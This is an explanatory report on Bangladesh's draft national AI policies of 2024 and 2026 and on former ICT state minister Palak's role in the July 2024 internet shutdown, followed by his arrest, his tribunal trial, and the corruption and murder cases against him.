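A legal guide, Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2024*, predicted that the government would soon bring the policy into force. But Hasina's government fell on 5 August 2024, a month before Huq's deadline for the AI law, and the policy remained a draft.

The interim government published its own draft, for 2026 to 2030, on 28 January 2026 and asked the public for comments. Nazam Laila, a researcher on the gig economy, helped write and edit it, according to SOAS, a university in London. The draft has four risk levels for AI systems, from prohibited to low-risk. High-risk uses, such as those in policing, health care and credit, would need human oversight and a prior assessment of their effects.

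| Issue | 2024 draft | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Plans to use AI on surveillance feeds for security and intelligence | Bans indiscriminate biometric surveillance and social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) |
| Oversight | The ICT Division sets up the main body; officials dominate its advisory council | An act of parliament creates an independent committee, which can recommend suspending a system |
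| Harm | No liability clause in the condensed text | Whoever deploys a high-risk system is liable for harm, regardless of intent |

The 2026 draft is stronger on all three points, at least on paper, but the difference on surveillance may be smaller than it looks. The ban covers "indiscriminate" surveillance, and the 2024 draft used the term "targeted detection", so a government could keep much of the earlier plan by calling it targeted.

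The new draft also estimated that automation could threaten up to 60.8 per cent of jobs in the garment industry, or about 2.7 million workers, Hasan reported in *Draft AI policy targets innovation, better public services*. The draft proposed AI lessons from grade 8, a national language model for Bangla, and a fund of Tk 200 to 250 crore for research and new products. The AI law that Huq had wanted drafted by September 2024 would now replace the policy only in 2030. Md Ashraful Goni, an academic in New York, praised the draft's attention to rights but warned that strict rules could slow new companies if the country lacked the technical capacity to apply them.

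Officials gave conflicting reasons for starting again. According to DigiBanglaTech's *Draft National AI Policy Released for Public Review and Feedback* (2026), the ICT Division said in a press release that the 2024 draft was largely "service-oriented" and tied to the political agenda of Smart Bangladesh, while the new policy put the foundations first. But Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb, who oversaw the ministry for the interim government, told Hasan that the earlier draft had focused mainly on infrastructure and the new one on delivering services.

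The press release describes the 2024 text better, since most of that text lists uses for AI. The political link is also clear, because the drafters named Smart Bangladesh as their goal. The interim government kept some of its predecessor's branding. According to Hasan, the new draft was also aligned with Vision 2041, the long-term plan behind Smart Bangladesh.

### The elected government

The interim government left office within weeks of publishing its draft. On 18 July 2026 Fakir Mahbub Anam, the minister responsible for ICT in Tarique Rahman's elected government, told a meeting in Shanghai that Bangladesh was "progressing rapidly" with a national AI policy, according to BSS's *Bangladesh formulating human-centric national AI Policy* (2026). He also mentioned guidelines for AI in the public sector and plans for AI centres of excellence in several regions, whereas Palak's division had planned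 a single national one.

Three weeks later, on 9 August, the prime minister's ICT adviser, Rehan Asif Asad, told business leaders in Dhaka that work on the policy would begin in the fourth quarter. A joint team from government, business, universities and research would write it, according to BSS's *Rehan Asif Asad outlines govt's five priorities for ICT, telecom* (2026). Asad's statement is probably more reliable than the minister's, because it came later and included a start date, and because the minister was presenting his country to a foreign audience. In early December 2026, Bangladesh apparently still had no AI policy in force.

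## The internet shutdown, arrest and trials, July 2024 to December 2026

When Palak took charge of posts and telecommunications in January 2024, the telecom regulator and the state-owned cable company came under him. Six months later, the government used them to shut down the internet in Bangladesh.

The protests began after a court ruling of 5 June 2024 restored quotas in government jobs. The security forces' crackdown in July and August killed over 800 people and seriously injured thousands, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

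### The shutdown

OONI (2025), which measures internet censorship, describes a series of shutdowns between 15 July and 5 August. Prosecutors say the government first slowed mobile data. On 18 July it cut off the whole country, with connections failing in some areas from about 4 pm and everywhere by about 9 pm. They stayed down until the afternoon of 23 July, when a few important users, such as banks, parliament and the military cantonment, got limited access. Mobile data returned on 28 July.

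The government kept Facebook and TikTok blocked until 31 July. It also restricted virtual private networks, which people use to get around such blocks. OONI found that these restrictions were strongest between 31 July and 5 August.

Internet traffic enters Bangladesh through submarine cables that land at Cox's Bazar and Kuakata, and through overland cables run by other companies. Gateway companies pass the bandwidth on to local internet providers. Anyone who can shut down the cables and gateways can therefore disconnect the country without contacting hundreds of small providers.

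Two telecom officials have told the International Crimes Tribunal how the shutdown happened. One works for the regulator, and the tribunal has kept his name secret. According to bdnews24.com's *Internet shut down via WhatsApp group on Palak’s orders* (2026), he set up a WhatsApp group called "18 July ICT Operations" for the cable and gateway companies, then messaged the gateways to shut down and reply "done". The other, Mirza Kamal Ahmed, ran the state submarine cable company at the time. He said no one had ever ordered the submarine cables shut down before and that the order left him "stunned", according to The Financial Express' *Former state minister Palak allegedly ordered internet shutdown during July protests* (2026).

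| Time on 18 July | What happened | Witness |
|---|---|---|
| 7 pm | The regulator's director general says Palak has ordered the overland cables shut | Regulator's official |
| About 8:45 pm | The director general tells the submarine cable company to shut down too | Kamal Ahmed |
| About 9 pm | Palak telephones to ask why the company has not complied | Kamal Ahmed |
| Within 15 minutes | Both submarine cables are off | Kamal Ahmed |

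The regulator's official heard of Palak's order only from his superior, but Kamal Ahmed says he spoke to Palak directly. Both men helped carry out the shutdown, so they had a reason to place responsibility higher up. But their accounts fit together closely, and investigators have seized the phone that the official used for the WhatsApp group. The Centre for Governance Studies, a research institute in Dhaka, gives the same sequence of events and adds that the overland cable companies asked for a written order but got a WhatsApp message.

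It is less clear who directed Palak. OONI found that officials gave most orders informally and that the roles of the ministry, the regulator and the state's telecom monitoring centre overlapped. Where there are no written orders, the tribunal has to reconstruct the chain of command from messages, recordings and memories.

### Palak's explanation

Palak blamed the internet outage on a data centre fire and damage by protesters to telecom equipment. On 23 July 2024 he visited the Disaster Management Building in Mohakhali, Dhaka, where internet providers pressed him to restore the service. He told them the fire had caused the outage and promised that service would resume that day.

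Imdadul Haque Molla, then president of the providers' association, described the visit in testimony to the tribunal on 12 April 2026. According to Daily Observer's *Govt orders internent blackout during July Uprising, says witness* (2026), he said the fire had broken out in the Disaster Management Building, not the data centre, and had damaged some fibre-optic cables outside. Another 15 or 16 data centres were working, so losing one should not have taken the whole country offline. Gateway operators had told the providers that the bandwidth had been cut off "from the ICT division level". Molla's account of the order was secondhand, but his technical point doesn't depend on it. A fire also can't explain why Palak would have telephoned the cable company to ask how long a shutdown would take.

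Palak also demanded that TikTok and Facebook's owner, Meta, answer for content the government wanted removed. That dispute might explain a block on the two platforms, but not the loss of all internet access.

Mohammad Tajul Islam, the tribunal's chief prosecutor at the time, later told reporters that Palak, under questioning, had said that he shut down the internet on Hasina's orders and lied when he blamed a fire. The Daily Star's *Internet was shut down on Hasina's orders* calls this a confession, but it relies on the prosecutor's summary of what Palak said. Tajul said that Palak's lawyers had been present, on the other side of a glass partition, and that there was no scope for coercion. Palak has since told the tribunal that the allegations against him are totally false. The cable official's evidence is therefore a firmer basis for judging the fire story than the reported confession.

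### Loss of office and arrest

Palak lost office when Hasina's government fell on 5 August 2024. Officials stopped him at Dhaka airport the next day. bdnews24.com dates his formal arrest to 15 August, while other accounts give 14 August. Police have since questioned him on remand several times in murder and attempted murder cases.

### The charges at the tribunal

Hasina's government created the tribunal in 2010 to try people accused of crimes during the 1971 war. After her fall, the interim government amended the tribunal's law, and prosecutors began bringing cases over the crackdown on the protests. The investigation into the shutdown started on 14 August 2024. Prosecutors filed formal charges against Palak and Hasina's son Joy, who had been her ICT adviser, on 4 December 2025. On 21 January 2026 the tribunal framed three charges, which opened the trial:

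- On the night of 14 July 2024 Palak, on Joy's instructions, incited violence on Facebook. The following day protesters at Dhaka University and other places came under attack from police and from armed supporters of the ruling party and its student wing.
- By shutting down the internet, the two men encouraged the use of lethal weapons and helped bring about at least 28 deaths.
- They aided the killing of 34 people in Uttara, in the north of Dhaka.

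Joy has not surrendered, so the tribunal is trying him in his absence.

Prosecutors have described Palak's role in different ways. In January they said that Joy had the idea for the shutdown, decided on it after consulting Hasina, and left Palak to carry it out, according to BSS's *ICT indicts Joy, Palak for facilitating crimes via internet shutdown* (2026), where "ICT" refers to the tribunal. In Tajul's account of the questioning, Hasina gave the order and Joy is not mentioned. Tajul went further in his opening statement on 18 February, and told reporters afterwards that both defendants were among the "key masterminds" of the killings and had taken a direct part in planning them, according to Daily Observer's *Joy, Palak ordered internet shutdown to conceal genocide* (2026). He also alleged that Palak had consulted Salman F Rahman, another of Hasina's advisers, about helping the violence.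 Palak may bear heavy responsibility if he passed on the prime minister's order to disconnect the country, but that would not necessarily mean he planned any killings.

The evidence that Palak ordered the shutdown is strong, but the link between the shutdown and particular deaths is harder to prove. Prosecutors say the blackout kept protesters from communicating and hid the violence from the world. Police were already firing on 18 July before the country went completely offline that evening, so the full blackout can't have caused those earlier killings. It could have made later killings easier, but prosecutors still need to show that it did and that Palak understood it would.

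The prosecutors may have better evidence than has come out so far. According to The Financial Express' *ICT prosecutors seek indictment of Joy, Palak* (2026), they have given the tribunal telephone recordings that a government agency made at the time. The prosecutors say the recordings refer to a decision to block eight social media apps, made after senior officials had discussed it. The newspaper does not identify the speakers.

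### Palak's defence and the witnesses

On 15 January 2026 Palak's lawyer, Liton Ahmed, and Joy's state-appointed lawyer asked the tribunal to dismiss the case, arguing that neither man was directly involved in the alleged crimes, according to DigiBanglaTech's *ICT Tribunal Sets Jan 21 for Charge Framing Against Joy, Palak* (2026). The prosecution responded with documents and data that it said proved the opposite. The tribunal rejected the request on 21 January, and Palak pleaded not guilty, as Daily Observer's *Trial against Joy, Palak begins, discharge pleas rejected* (2026) reports. Bonik Barta's *Trial opens for Joy, Palak on crimes against humanity charges* reports that the judges rejected bail petitions, which is probably a reporting error, since Joy was not in custody.

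The argument about direct involvement is a better defence against the charges over killings than against the evidence about the shutdown. Palak could have telephoned the cable company without taking part in any shooting. But his reported plea covers all the allegations, and his lawyers' reported arguments don't explain the call.

The first witness, Tanvir Hassan Zoha, testified in early March about the exhibits that investigators had seized and where and when they had found them. Zoha is a prosecutor and special investigation officer at the tribunal, according to The Financial Express' *First witness testifies against Joy and Palak over ‘internet blackout killings’*. The reliability of his evidence therefore depends on the exhibits and the record of how investigators handled them. The defence has cross-examined him.

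The ninth witness, on 13 September, was Shabab Hossain Meher, a 23-year-old law graduate who had helped lead the protests at BRAC University in Dhaka. He said that on 18 July the police, an elite police unit and supporters of the ruling party had attacked a sit-in at the university's gate with batons, tear gas and shotguns. He also said that Palak had carried out the blackout on Hasina's orders and under Joy's supervision, according to Manab Zamin's *কাঠগড়ায় দাঁড়িয়ে পলকের ৩ আর্জি* ("Palak's three requests from the dock", 2026). As a student organiser, he could describe the violence at first hand but was in a much weaker position to know who gave orders inside the government, so his account of the blackout adds little to the telecom officials' testimony.

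Palak asked for two hours to pray, eat and talk to his lawyer before the cross-examination of Meher. The prosecutor, Gazi Monawar Hossain Tamim, opposed the request. Palak also complained that guards had brought him the short distance from the vehicle to the cells in a helmet and bulletproof jacket, with his hands cuffed behind his back, although doctors had advised him to wear nothing heavy on his head. Tamim replied that security was a matter for the police. Palak then told the judges that their computers ran a pirated copy of Windows and said that this was risky. Tamim promised to ask IT experts about it, and the judges said that no one should use pirated software there.

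Prosecutors have listed 32 witnesses, including forensic experts and relatives of people who died. At the pace of the first six months, the remaining 23 would take well over a year more, although prosecutors may not call them all. The case was apparently still at the witness stage in early December 2026.

### Whether the tribunal is fair

Critics of the tribunal have mainly addressed its general rules and practice, and the most detailed criticism does not mention Palak's trial. In July 2026 Human Rights Watch reported that the tribunal had completed six trials since Hasina's fall, convicting 62 people, 42 of them in their absence, and sentencing 16 to death. The organisation had followed more than a dozen cases and found witness statements that shared incriminating passages, sometimes almost word for word. In one case a six-line passage appeared in 14 statements. Human Rights Watch supports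 holding people to account for the abuses under Hasina but warned that the trials could lead to political opponents being imprisoned on false grounds.

David Bergman (2026), a journalist who covers the tribunal for the website Justice Info, found that it had not refused any request for an arrest warrant since August 2024 and had not released anyone on bail. Defendants can appeal to a higher court only after a final judgment or against a sentence for contempt, so they cannot appeal against their detention.

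The criticisms of trials in absentia apply to Joy but not to Palak, who attends the hearings and has his own lawyer. Bergman points out that a state-appointed lawyer has no contact with an absent client and so can't check facts with him or find his witnesses. The law allows a trial to begin three weeks after the defence receives the evidence. In Palak's case, about 11 weeks passed between the formal charges and the opening statement, which is longer than the legal minimum but still short for a case about dozens of deaths.

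The limits on cross-examination matter more for Palak. The judges do not let defence lawyers ask witnesses about differences between their testimony and their earlier statements to investigators, though ordinary Bangladeshi courts allow such questions. If Kamal Ahmed or the regulator's official had first given investigators a different account of 18 July, Palak's lawyer could not use it to challenge them. Nothing published so far suggests that either man did.

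The tribunal may also accept United Nations reports without formal proof. In February 2025, the UN human rights office published a report on the 2024 protests, and the judges have relied on it to settle a disputed cause of death in the trial over the killing of Abu Sayeed. They could also use it to settle disputed facts in Palak's case.

The tribunal's judges have called its founding law "a living embodiment" of due process, Bergman reports. Tajul's remarks about the glass partition were more specific, but they covered only Palak's questioning. Md Aminul Islam, who had replaced Tajul by April 2026, defended the trials again in November, after an Indian newspaper reported on the idea of a retrial for Hasina. According to Manab Zamin, he said that both India and Bangladesh had abolished retrials for defendants who stayed away from their trials, and he asked how India could recommend something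 it did not practise. His reply did not address cross-examination or bail, the points that affect Palak most.

### The corruption case

The Anti-Corruption Commission filed a separate case against Palak on 12 December 2024. It alleges that he acquired assets worth Tk 87.35 million (about $730,000 at the time) that his known income cannot explain. It also alleges money laundering through 25 bank accounts in his name, with deposits of Tk 320.50 million and withdrawals of Tk 298.47 million. These figures come from the case statement quoted in bdnews24.com's *Former ICT state minister Palak says, 'Rusty handcuffs have bloodied his hands'* (2026).

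Adding the deposits to the withdrawals gives almost Tk 619 million, but that counts much of the same money twice. Even the deposits alone don't measure his income, because a transfer between his accounts would appear as a new deposit. The figure for assets is more serious, at over 400 times the movable property in his 2008 affidavit. But Palak earned money legally in the 16 years between, so this comparison can't show how much of his wealth, if any, was illegal. The commission has to establish that by comparing his assets with his income year by year.

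The commission had not finished its investigation when the case came up on 28 September 2026, more than 21 months after it began. The court gave the commission until 23 November to submit its report. By early December, newspapers had apparently not reported that it had done so.

Officers kept Palak in the court's lock-up during the September hearing. As they took him back to the prison van, he raised his hands and said that rusty handcuffs had made them bleed. His lawyer, Tarikul Islam, said Palak meant that he had been denied justice because he had spent a long time in jail without bail while the police kept adding new cases.

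### Murder and attempted murder cases

The other cases concern people killed or wounded during the 2024 protests. In these cases, the police often ask a magistrate to "show" a prisoner as arrested, which places someone already in custody under arrest in another case. A prisoner who gets bail in one case can then remain in jail because of another.

On 18 October 2026, a Dhaka magistrate again showed Palak as arrested, along with Anisul Huq, the former law minister, over the attempted murder of a driver named Mamun in Jatrabari, in the south-east of the city. According to bdnews24.com's *কাঠগড়ায় ১৮ মিনিট* ("18 minutes in the dock", 2026), the investigating officer had applied for the order on 30 September, more than two years after the protests. Palak often speaks to reporters at the court, but he said nothing to them that day.
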